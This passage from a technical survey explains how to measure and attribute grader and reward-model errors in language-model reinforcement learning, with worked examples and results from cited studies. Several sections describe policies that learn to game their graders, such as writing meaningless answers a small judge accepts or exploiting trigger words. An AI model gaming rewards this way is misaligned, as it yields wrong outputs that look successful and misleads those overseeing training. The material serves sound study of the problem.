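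The dimension is ten for the birthdays of ten people, because every combination of dates is possible. It is infinite for an unlimited number of people, and labels for some of them don't help predict the labels for the others. If the class contains only 1,000 rules, the dimension is at most nine, because labelling ten pairs in every possible way would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different rules.

The theorem covers the worst case, so a reward model may still do well on an unlearnable class if users keep asking about the same few people. A class with finite dimension is learnable in principle, but the dimension can be so large that learning the class is impractical. For ten million people's birthdays, the developer might need labels for nearly all of them.

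## Measuring the grader's errors on the model's own outputs

A reward model that scores 90% on a public test may do much worse in training. The test uses outputs from other models, but in training the reward model grades outputs from the current policy, which changes with every update. A developer therefore has to measure the reward model's errors on the policy's own outputs and repeat the measurement as the policy changes.

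### An audit at three points in training

The developer saves copies of the policy at the start, middle and end of training and draws outputs from each copy for the same prompts. The grader scores all of them. Experts then give reference judgements on a sample without seeing the grader's scores. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
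| Share of outputs that are wrong | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| False positive rate (wrong outputs that the grader accepts) | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| False negative rate (right outputs that the grader rejects) | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| Grader's overall accuracy | 91% | 91% | 90% |

Overall accuracy barely changes while the false positive rate quadruples. The policy makes fewer mistakes by the end, but the grader accepts a much larger share of those that remain. Gupta and Joshi, whose October 2026 survey covers 58 studies of grader errors, recommend reporting both rates separately at the start and end of training.

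A developer using a reward model needs a rule for when an output counts as accepted. GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The developer can therefore reasonably count an output as accepted if it scores above the average for its prompt.

The highest-scoring outputs need extra labels, because training and best-of-N select for them. A random sample of 200 outputs would include only about ten from the top 5%. The developer could instead label 100 from the top 5% and 100 from the rest. If 30 of the top group and 18 of the others are wrong, the overall error rate is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 18% = 18.6%. Pooling the two groups without these weights would give 24%.

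Labeling a few answers to each of many prompts is better than labeling many answers to each of a few prompts. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which a checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 across eight answers to the same prompt. By the standard formula for clustered samples, those eight answers carry about as much information as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones.

An audit during training can catch failures that a fixed test misses. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a policy on maths problems with a rule-based checker and a small language model that re-examined the checker's rejections. At each checkpoint, they drew answers to 1,000 training questions and used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference. (On a separate sample, GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators.)

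Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned the small grading model. On a fixed test, it then recovered 62% of the right answers that the checker had rejected, up from 49%, and its precision rose too. But after about 450 steps of training a policy with it, the rewards it gave rose sharply and the rewards GPT-4o gave later fell steeply, because the policy had learned to write meaningless answers that the grader accepted. At its best, this policy averaged 55.6% on maths benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for one trained with the original small model and 55.0% for one trained with the checker alone.

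### Published error rates and their denominators

Gupta and Joshi's survey is a convenient guide to published error rates, but readers need the original papers to see what each percentage is a share of. Its figures for rule-based maths checkers come from Huang and colleagues, who tested three checkers on a strong open model's answers to questions from four datasets. Precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, was at least 0.99 after rounding. Recall, the share of right answers that the checker accepted, averaged between 0.86 and 0.93, so the checkers rejected 7–14% of right answers on average, such as "45°" when the answer key had π/4. On general-science questions, recall was 0.35 to 0.58.

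High precision doesn't guarantee a low false positive rate. Suppose a checker has a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.90, and the policy gets 800 of 1,000 answers right. The checker accepts 720 right answers and about 7.3 wrong ones, which is 4% of the 200 wrong answers. If the policy gets 950 right, a checker with the same precision and recall accepts about 8.6 of the 50 wrong answers, or 17%.

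The survey also reports that 38.5% of audited rejections were correct answers. This figure comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which examined 226,000 maths answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models both marked 87,000 of these as correct, and a manual check of 200 found only one mistake. The paper's abstract wrongly describes the 38.5% as a share of all the model's answers. The model gave four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems, so the 87,000 make up less than 9% of the total. The share was higher in training on hard questions, where correct answers marked wrong made up about 20% of all answers.

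A grader can miss far more errors when the answers come from a stronger model. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-72B to check maths answers without an answer key. Its true negative rate, the share of wrong answers it rejected, was 68% for Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% for the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, whereas strong models tend to build a coherent solution on an early error.

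Even if the grader accepted every right answer, its J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) would have fallen from 0.68 to 0.17. But this compares two different models, not stages of one model's training. J may well fall in the same way as a policy improves, but Gupta and Joshi treat this as a hypothesis for graders that have an answer key.

The type of grader does not reliably predict whether accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones will be the dominant error. In one study in the survey, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers on a maths benchmark and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. But in another study, a maths reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. Error rates also depend on the grader's settings. Four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between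 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten correct answers, so an audit should use the exact configuration from training.

### Testing whether errors follow a feature of the output

Gupta and Joshi call a grader's errors random if they depend only on whether the output is right, and systematic if they also depend on another feature of it, such as its format. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy can produce that feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

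Suppose the audit includes 200 wrong outputs, 100 that sound confident and 100 that are hedged, and the grader accepts 80 of them. If its errors were random, it would accept about 40 from each group. A split of 64 confident outputs and 16 hedged ones would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

Confidence might still not be the cause, because the policy may sound more confident on certain kinds of question. To check, the developer can rewrite the outputs in a different tone without changing their content, then grade them again. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar test of a grader that scores individual reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased the trained policy's answers, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared.

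A developer who tests 20 irrelevant features at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm. Searching for features in half of the audited outputs and confirming them in the other half avoids most of these false alarms. Checking whether a feature becomes more common during training also helps. If confident wrong answers grow from 5% of outputs to 15%, the policy is probably learning to produce them.

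Some of a grader's weaknesses won't appear in the policy's outputs because the policy hasn't learned to exploit them. Huang and colleagues tested graders with deliberately worthless answers. The small grader that had worked well in training accepted more than 20% of the answers in each of several categories, though the policy had never exploited this. They suspect the policy was too weak to do so, in which case a stronger policy might succeed with the same grader.

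### Wrong verdicts and wrong rubrics

Many graders for open-ended tasks use a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. The model may give a wrong verdict, for example by giving credit for a source that the answer doesn't cite. The rubric may also be wrong, even if the model applies it correctly. Suppose the rubric for the phone question awards points for a direct answer, a friendly tone and a mention of the feature. An answer that cheerfully and falsely claims the phone has 5G would earn full marks, even from a better judging model.

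Experts can separate the rubric's errors from the judging model's by applying the rubric themselves to the wrong outputs that the grader accepted. Suppose 50 of 80 such outputs still pass. The rubric caused those 50 errors, and the judging model misapplied the rubric to the other 30. Replacing the judging model could correct at most 30 of the 80 false positives.

Gupta and Joshi describe a medical experiment in which both problems appeared. With a weak judging model, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't actually meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judging model, there was no such trend. Yet when other models compared answers without the rubric, they rated the base model's answers above the trained policy's on 78.4% of prompts. This is good evidence that more accurate verdicts had not solved the problem, although those models have their own biases,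 so the figure doesn't measure how bad the rubric was.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose 1% of a policy's outputs are wrong but score higher than everything else, and the reward model ranks all other outputs correctly. If we pick two outputs at random, the reward model misranks them only when exactly one is overrated, which happens 2% of the time. Its accuracy is therefore 98%. In best-of-N, one overrated output is enough to give the user a wrong answer:

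chance of at least one among N outputs = 1 − 0.99^N

This is 10% for N = 10 and 63% for N = 100. Drawing more outputs makes the result worse, even though the reward model and the policy haven't changed.

Training can magnify even rarer errors. Lukas, summarising a 2025 conference paper with several co-authors, explains why low error on a reward model's training data doesn't guarantee low regret. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. The theorem for RLHF applies even with a KL penalty, as long as for every prompt there is some bad answer that the starting model is sufficiently unlikely to give. A reward model can greatly overrate that answer with almost no effect on its average error.

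For example, suppose the starting model gives one bad answer once in a million times. The answer deserves 0 but the reward model gives it 1, while every other answer correctly gets 0.2. The reward model's average error on the starting model's answers is then one in a million. Maximising the reward minus a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.05, this raises the bad answer's probability relative to the others by a factor of e^16, or about 8.9 million. The bad answer then makes up 90% of the policy's output, for a regret of 90%.

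Lukas stresses that this is a worst case. It assumes that the reward model makes this particular error and that training finds the optimal policy. 100,000 draws from the starting model would have only about a 10% chance of including the bad answer. A small enough average error would restore the guarantee, but the required error shrinks with the probability of the rarest answer, so reaching it is usually impractical.

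More common errors matter most when they affect high-scoring outputs, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Chasing the Tail*. They assume that the starting model's answers have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that the reward model may shuffle these scores. After optimal training with a KL penalty, the average true score is:

∫ t(u) · e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du, with u running from 0 to 1

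Here u is the reward model's score and t(u) is the true score of the answers that receive it. With β = 0.05, an answer that the reward model scores at 1 counts about 22,000 times as much as one it scores at 0.5.

Suppose one reward model ranks the better half of the answers in reverse order and another reverses the worse half. Each misranks a quarter of random pairs, so both are 75% accurate. By the formula, a policy trained on the model that reverses the worse half would beat a random answer from the starting model 95% of the time. A policy trained on the other model would do so only 55% of the time, hardly better than with no training. The formula assumes that equally good answers get equal scores, so it doesn't cover a grader that scores confident answers higher than equally good hedged ones.

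Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve accuracy among good answers in practice. GPT-4.1 wrote rubrics, then refined them by looking for differences between pairs of answers. A small Qwen model trained with the original rubrics beat a stronger version of itself on 31.3% of general prompts. Refining the rubrics raised this to 33.5% with one pair of good answers, 36.8% with one pair of excellent answers, and 39.7% with four varied pairs of excellent answers.

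GPT-4.1 also chose the winners, so part of the gain may reflect its own preferences. But scores rose too on a health benchmark with criteria from experts, from 0.30 to 0.35. Some of the gain may come from excellent answers leading to better criteria in general, rather than from more accurate grading of the best answers.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Accuracy measures whether a reward model puts answers in the right order, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart their scores are. If four answers score 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503, the order may be perfect, but training will barely move the policy towards the best one. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward model's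 scores for the starting policy's answers to a prompt. If V falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold.

They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, treating the scores of an existing reward model as the truth. One of the reward models they tested kept the true ranking but squeezed the scores together, which gave it perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. Training against it raised the true reward more slowly than training against less accurate reward models, including one that ranked only 66% of the policy's answer pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.63. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

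These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was built to demonstrate the effect. The advantage of less accurate models was also temporary. In the first couple of passes, training on some of them produced a higher true reward than training on the true reward itself, but with longer training the true reward they produced levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. A short training run with the reference judgement as grader could therefore make the grader gap look too small or even negative. Best-of-N doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the order of the scores.

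Variance in a reward model's scores helps only if it reflects real differences in quality. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a prompt that asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. One popular reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both had won titles. A player who hadn't won scored −18.8, slightly better than Farah. On a benchmark of questions with several right answers, the same reward model scored right answers clearly above wrong ones 99.2% of the time, but gave equally good answers roughly equal scores only 42.4% of the time.

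A policy can learn to optimize for these meaningless differences. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore grouped answers with similar scores and gave each group a single reward. This improved results by more than a standard deviation in ten of 24 comparisons using one base model, and they report no significant losses in the other 14. That summary is a little generous, because in one of the 14, average maths accuracy fell from 51.6% to 33.4%, and the loss wasn't significant only because a single failed run made the results vary so much.

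An audit can distinguish the two kinds of variance if experts also mark which answers are equally good. If most of the spread in scores is between equally good answers, high variance is a warning sign.

### Errors that do no harm or even help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which outputs become more likely during training and find two kinds of error that are usually harmless. One is a wrong score that is still below the policy's initial average. If the average is 0.5, an answer that deserves 0.3 but gets 0.1 becomes less likely with either score. This doesn't apply when the grader badly underrates one of the best answers. The other is a wrong score for an output that the starting policy almost never produces, as long as training is short enough. This is compatible with Lukas's theorem, which concerns the policy training would reach if it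 found the optimum.

An error can even help if it stops the policy from settling for mediocre answers. In the simplest case that Shang and colleagues study, an output's score inside the model, which determines its probability, initially changes at this rate:

rate = the output's probability × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Suppose the policy gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 60% of the time and a bad one otherwise.

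| | True reward | Rate | Reward with the error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent answer (1%) | 1 | 0.007 | 1 | 0.010 |
| Mediocre answer (60%) | 0.5 | 0.114 | 0 | −0.006 |
| Bad answer (39%) | 0 | −0.121 | 0 | −0.004 |

With the true rewards, the average is 0.31 and the mediocre answer gains about 16 times as fast as the excellent one, because the policy produces it much more often. If the grader wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of zero, only the excellent answer gains. Shang and colleagues prove that mediocre answers can stall training for an arbitrarily long time. The proof covers a simplified policy with one prompt and exact calculations instead of samples.

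In tests on real language models, measures of reward-model accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. In tasks with a checkable answer, giving credit for partly correct outputs could slow learning when the policy was much more likely to produce them than fully correct ones.

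Strict grading can leave a policy with little to learn from early in training, so it isn't always safer. If 1% of the policy's answers are fully correct, only about 8% of groups of eight answers contain a fully correct one.

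## Replacing the grader to see how much error it causes

To measure the grader gap, a developer trains the same starting model twice, changing only the grader, and scores both finished policies with the reference judgement. In the running example, the policy trained with the actual grader had an error rate of 20% and the one trained with the reference judgement had an error rate of 14%, a gap of 6 points.

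The main obstacle to using experts as the grader is the number of outputs they would have to mark. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small models on arithmetic, and even there a full run produced 128,000 outputs, more than experts can mark. Researchers therefore use a large reward model in place of the experts, predict the result without training, or start with a nearly perfect grader and add errors to it.

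### A reward model in place of the experts

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues used most of the labels to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored it with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell.

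For best-of-N, a simple curve described the gain in gold score:

gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants for each proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. In the formula for reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d.

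They also compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from training, but the gold scores of both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same difference between proxy and gold scores. This is some evidence that larger policies don't exploit a flawed grader more, though it covers only two sizes of an old model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference comparisons, so removing the reward model doesn't remove over-optimisation.

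The √(log M) growth that Aouad and colleagues found for M preference comparisons is part of a fuller formula, in which the gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). K is the allowed KL divergence, which limits how far the policy can move. Once K exceeds what the data supports, further optimisation risks making the policy worse. The safe K grows only with the logarithm of M, so 100 times as much data raises it by about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100). Two graders trained on different amounts of data will therefore have different best stopping points, and comparing them at a single value of K can favour one of them.

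### Predicting the gap without training

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show how to predict the result of a grader swap from the starting model's answers alone. As before, ideal training on a reward r with a KL penalty of strength λ multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/λ)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Training on r may also change some other reward, r′. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the average change in r′ for a prompt is:

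change in r′ = Cov(r′, e^(r/λ) / Z)

The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers, so training on r improves r′ to the extent that the answers it makes more common score higher under r′.

The developer draws answers from the starting model and scores each one with both the actual grader and the reference judgement. The reference judgement always serves as r′. Using it as r too predicts the result of training on the reference, and using the actual grader as r predicts the result of training on that grader. The difference between the two predictions is the grader gap under ideal training. If the trained policy does worse than the prediction for its grader, the difference is a policy shortfall, which covers both imperfect training and the limits of the architecture.

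Anyone applying this should use the formula in the paper's Theorem 2. Definition 1, which adapts the theorem for use with samples, swaps the two rewards in its joint term, multiplying r by e^(r′/λ) instead of r′ by e^(r/λ). The mistake has no effect when both rewards are the same, but replacing the grader requires two different rewards.

### A worked example

Suppose 50% of the starting model's outputs are right, 40% are plainly wrong and 10% are convincingly wrong. The reference judgement gives right outputs 1 point and the others 0. The penalty strength λ is about 0.46, so each reward point multiplies an output's probability by 9 before rescaling. One flawed grader gives convincingly wrong outputs 1 point, and a worse one gives them 2.

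| | Start | Reference judgement | Convincing errors score 1 | Convincing errors score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| Plainly wrong | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Convincingly wrong | 10 | 10 | 90 | 810 |
| Total | 100 | 500 | 580 | 1,300 |
| Error rate | 50% | 10.0% | 22.4% | 65.4% |

The grader gap is 12.4 points for the first flawed grader and 55.4 points for the second, which leaves the policy worse than it was before training. (With the swapped term from Definition 1, the 22.4% would come out as 20.7%.)

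The gap also depends on the penalty:

| Each point multiplies probability by | Reference judgement | Convincing errors score 1 | Convincing errors score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.0% | 31.8% | 46.4% |
| 9 | 10.0% | 22.4% | 65.4% |
| 81 | 1.2% | 17.3% | 94.2% |

Weakening the penalty that holds the policy close to the starting model reduces errors when convincing errors only tie with right answers, because training still removes the obvious errors, but it increases errors sharply when convincing errors outscore right answers. The 10% error rate under the reference judgement comes entirely from this penalty, so it could fall further.

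Suppose the real policy, trained with the first flawed grader, has a 27% error rate. Its policy shortfall is 27 − 22.4 = 4.6 points. With the second grader, the shortfall could easily be negative. If training stopped early at a 45% error rate, that rate would be about 20 points lower than predicted, and a better training algorithm would raise it.

### How far real training falls short of the prediction

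Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared training methods with the theoretical limit on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and giving safe replies with a 7-billion-parameter one. They scored each policy with the reward it was meant to maximise, so grader errors played no part. Best-of-N came close to the limit at every KL divergence. Despite an extensive search for good settings, the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO fell well short, as did DPO, which trains directly on comparisons.

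A predicted grader gap can therefore differ a lot from the gap between two real training runs. The result also suggests a cheap version of the swap, which is to let both graders choose from the same N answers. In the worked example with N = 4, the reference judgement picks a wrong answer only when all four are wrong, which happens 0.5⁴ = 6% of the time. The grader that gives convincing errors 2 points picks a wrong answer whenever at least one of the four is convincingly wrong or all four are plainly wrong:

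1 − 0.9⁴ + 0.4⁴ = 37%

This needs only four reference judgements per prompt. The covariance estimate usually stabilised with fewer than a thousand answers per prompt, but 200 prompts with a thousand answers each would need 200,000 judgements. Weak penalties require even more answers, because a few high-scoring answers dominate the average.

Both methods can also miss the very rare overrated answers in Lukas's worst case, so the predicted gap will be too small if training later finds one.

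Another practical swap replaces one reward model with the average of several. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging n models shrinks their independent errors at a rate of about 1/√n but leaves the errors they share. If the average of ten retrained reward models produces a much better policy than a single one does, chance differences between reward models caused much of the gap. If it doesn't, the error more likely comes from the preference data or something else the models share.

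### Adding random errors to a good grader

In programming and mathematics, tests and answer keys can serve as a nearly perfect grader. Researchers can then add known errors to this grader and measure how much worse the policy becomes.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped some of the grader's verdicts. They summarise a grader by J, the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

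| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Their theory explains the pattern. If p is the share of a policy's answers that are wrong, then in the simplest case GRPO changes it at this rate:

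rate = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, p shrinks towards zero, and a lower J mainly slows this down. When J is zero, there is no overall direction, and when it is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate": given enough training, any grader with a positive J should lead to the same final accuracy.

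The experiment lasted only two passes through the data, so it confirms the change of direction at J = 0 better than it confirms the claim about final accuracy. The theory itself predicts that the latter claim fails when there is a KL penalty, because the policy then settles where the reward balances the pull of the starting model, and a lower J leaves more errors at that point. For attribution, the loss after a fixed amount of training still counts. A developer who stops after two passes with a J of 0.3 has a grader gap of about 5 or 6 points, even if unlimited training would have closed it.

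Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are especially harmful, because they did more damage than false negatives at the same J of 0.3. Their formula suggests that this depends on how good the policy is. When 87% of answers are wrong, a grader with only false negatives rarely gives a reward, so σ is small, each reward has a large effect, and learning is more than twice as fast as with only false positives. Once fewer than half the answers are wrong, the formula predicts faster learning with only false positives. This comparison applies only to random errors.

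Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that the way errors cluster also matters. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and sometimes flipped the test results for every answer in a group. Flipping 20% of groups lowered average reward by less than 1 point (95% interval: a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8), and flipping 30% lowered it by about 2. Flipping individual answers was worse. At a rate of 10%, it reduced the final reward from 0.884 to 0.863, while flipping 10% of groups left it at 0.883.

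Because GRPO rewards answers relative to their group, flipping every grade in a group reverses the update from that group. If this happens to 20% of groups, the wrong updates cancel part of the 80% that are right, leaving 60% of the signal on average. Flipping the grades of individual answers instead scrambles the comparisons within a group.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's reward peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 with the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's own scores rose. These are single runs, but they suggest that a real judge's mistakes can do far more damage than moderate random noise.

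### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues tested such mistakes directly. They took a perfect checker for sums with decimals and gave it one fault at a time.

| Fault in the checker | Accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy of OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
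| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and rejected formats mostly delay learning, because the policy can still earn rewards by being right. Even a checker that rejected every English answer only delayed Qwen, which learned to answer in Chinese. Rewarding the word "python" leads to collapse. Rewarding near misses or the word "Certainly" leads to a plateau, because the policy soon earns the reward every time and has nothing left to learn from.

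The two words have such different effects because of the behaviour that comes with them. A policy that learns to open with "Certainly" still does the sum, but one that learns to write "python" also writes a program it can't run and then makes up the output.

Egashira and colleagues measure a trigger's conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse than average the outputs containing it are by the true reward. They trained separate OLMo models with 51 three-word triggers. Frequent triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse, and frequent triggers with a positive one tended to cause a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage usually faded away. A developer can estimate a trigger's frequency and conditional advantage from the starting model's outputs if the audit has already identified the trigger.

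The checker's initial error rate was a poor guide to the quality of the trained policy. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer false positives at the start but produced worse policies, probably because the reward pushed them to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate. The harm also depends on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the checker's fault involving that word did it no harm. The same grader can have a grader gap of zero with one policy and over 80 points with another.

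When a perfect grader was used for one training step in ten, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it for every second step. The policies usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct sums. A developer who can get reference judgements for a tenth of the outputs could therefore fix some grader problems, but a run that included those judgements would make the grader look safer than it is on its own.

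### How noise can be both harmless and destructive

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion from Plesner and colleagues. They re-examined a set of supposedly wrong answer keys that Shao and colleagues had used to argue that wrong labels do little harm, and found that about 16% were right. They removed those and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard maths benchmark, was 9 points lower than when it was trained with correct keys, and no better than that of a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

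The harm grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from an average of 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Algorithms designed to tolerate noise didn't help. Zhu and Kang tried five, and at 50% wrong keys, all of them fell at least 3 points short of ordinary training on correct keys.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two results by pointing out that they involve different kinds of noise. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so the errors tended to cancel out. Zhu and Kang's wrong keys stayed the same and came from the model's own mistakes, so training rewarded the policy for wrong answers it already tended to give.

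Average J doesn't show this difference. Suppose 80% of the questions have correct keys, for a J of 1. On the other 20%, the key is a common wrong answer, so the grader rejects every right answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, for a J of −0.5. The average is 0.7. If the policy learned each question separately, it would end up right only on the 80% with correct keys. If the errors were random and J were 0.7 on every question, it would eventually get all of them right, according to Rad and colleagues' theory.

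Models also differ in how much random noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by less than 4 points, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. The theory predicts only slower learning at that level.

Zhu and Kang also swapped the grader for 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for turning plain English into database queries, by correcting the reference answers to 372 of them. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions and tested them on a separately corrected benchmark. The original errors reduced accuracy by 5.7% to 12.1%. Human annotators had made these errors in their ordinary work, so the result is better evidence about real training data than experiments with artificial noise.

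### When a useless grader seems to work

A small difference in results between two graders doesn't prove that the original grader is good. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The random grader had a J of zero and contained no information about which answers were right, but a developer who saw only these two runs might conclude from the 7.7-point gap that it was fairly good.

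The gains were small or negative for Llama and OLMo2 models, and they largely vanished on a newer maths competition. Researchers still disagree about what caused the gains. Some argue that clipping, a step in the training algorithm that limits how fast probabilities change, amplified the model's existing, useful habit of reasoning in code. Others argue that the model had memorised the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. A third group argues that the effect of clipping is too small to matter and that strong models from other families can gain as well.

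A grader swap needs control runs in which the reward does not depend on correctness. Suppose the starting model has a 50% error rate. Training with the actual grader reduces this to 35%, and training with the reference judgement reduces it to 25%, so the grader gap is 10 points. If rewarding only the format also reduces errors to 35%, the actual grader's judgements of correctness have contributed nothing, which the 10-point gap alone would not show.

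### Controls for a grader swap

| Control | Problem it guards against |
|---|---|
| Extra runs with random rewards and format-only rewards | Gains that don't depend on judging correctness |
| A second family of models | A quirk of one starting model |
| Test questions written after the model's training data ends | Memorised answers |
| The same prompts, number of labels, training steps and penalty | Differences that have nothing to do with the grader's accuracy |
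| Results at several points in training | Mistaking slow learning for lasting harm, or missing a later collapse |
| A reference judgement that played no part in training | A policy that has learned to fool the judge |
| Several runs with each grader | Chance differences between runs |

If the developer compares each grader's policy at its best point in training, they should use one set of prompts to choose that point and another to measure the error rate. Using the same prompts for both steps makes the two policies look better than they are, and it favours the grader whose policy was tested at more points.

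The number of runs determines how small a gap the experiment can detect. In Plesner and colleagues' four runs with the real tests, the final reward had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so a difference of up to about 3.6 points between two single runs could easily be due to chance. Four runs with each grader would lower that threshold to about 2.3 points, which is enough to detect the 6-point gap in the running example but not a gap of 1 or 2 points.

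## Testing whether the model can represent and learn the right behaviour

In the running example, the assistant still gets 14% of prompts wrong when it trains with the reference judgement as grader. The floor accounts for 7 of those 14 points. For any other error, such as a wrong letter count, there are three possible explanations:

- No setting of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would produce the right count.
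- Some setting would, but training didn't find it.
- The model can already produce the right count, but not in response to this prompt.

If no setting works, the error belongs to the representation gap. Otherwise it belongs to the training shortfall, because a better-trained policy of the same size would answer the original prompt correctly. The last two explanations are still worth separating, since rewording a prompt takes much less work than retraining a model.

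### When no setting of the weights would work

Kalai and colleagues give a precise measure of what a class of models can't do. They return to the Is-It-Valid problem, in which a language model acts as a classifier on an even mix of right and wrong answers, but they now let the threshold for accepting an answer take any value from 0 to 1. If G is the set of all such classifiers, with every setting of the weights and every threshold, then:

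opt(G) = the lowest error rate of any classifier in G

A high opt(G) forces a high error rate when the model writes answers, by the same link between sorting and generating that gave the bound for birthdays. For multiple-choice questions with one right answer and C options:

error ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt(G)

With four options and an opt(G) of 20%, every model in the class gets at least 30% of questions wrong. This version of the bound has no miscalibration term, so it also holds after reinforcement learning.

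The proof uses a random threshold, so the chance of accepting an answer equals the model's probability of giving it. If the model's error rate is e, the classifier on average rejects a share e of the right answers and accepts a share e/(C − 1) of the wrong ones. Its average error rate is half the sum of these shares, or e / (2(1 − 1/C)). Some threshold does at least as well as the average, so opt(G) is at most this average, and rearranging gives the bound.

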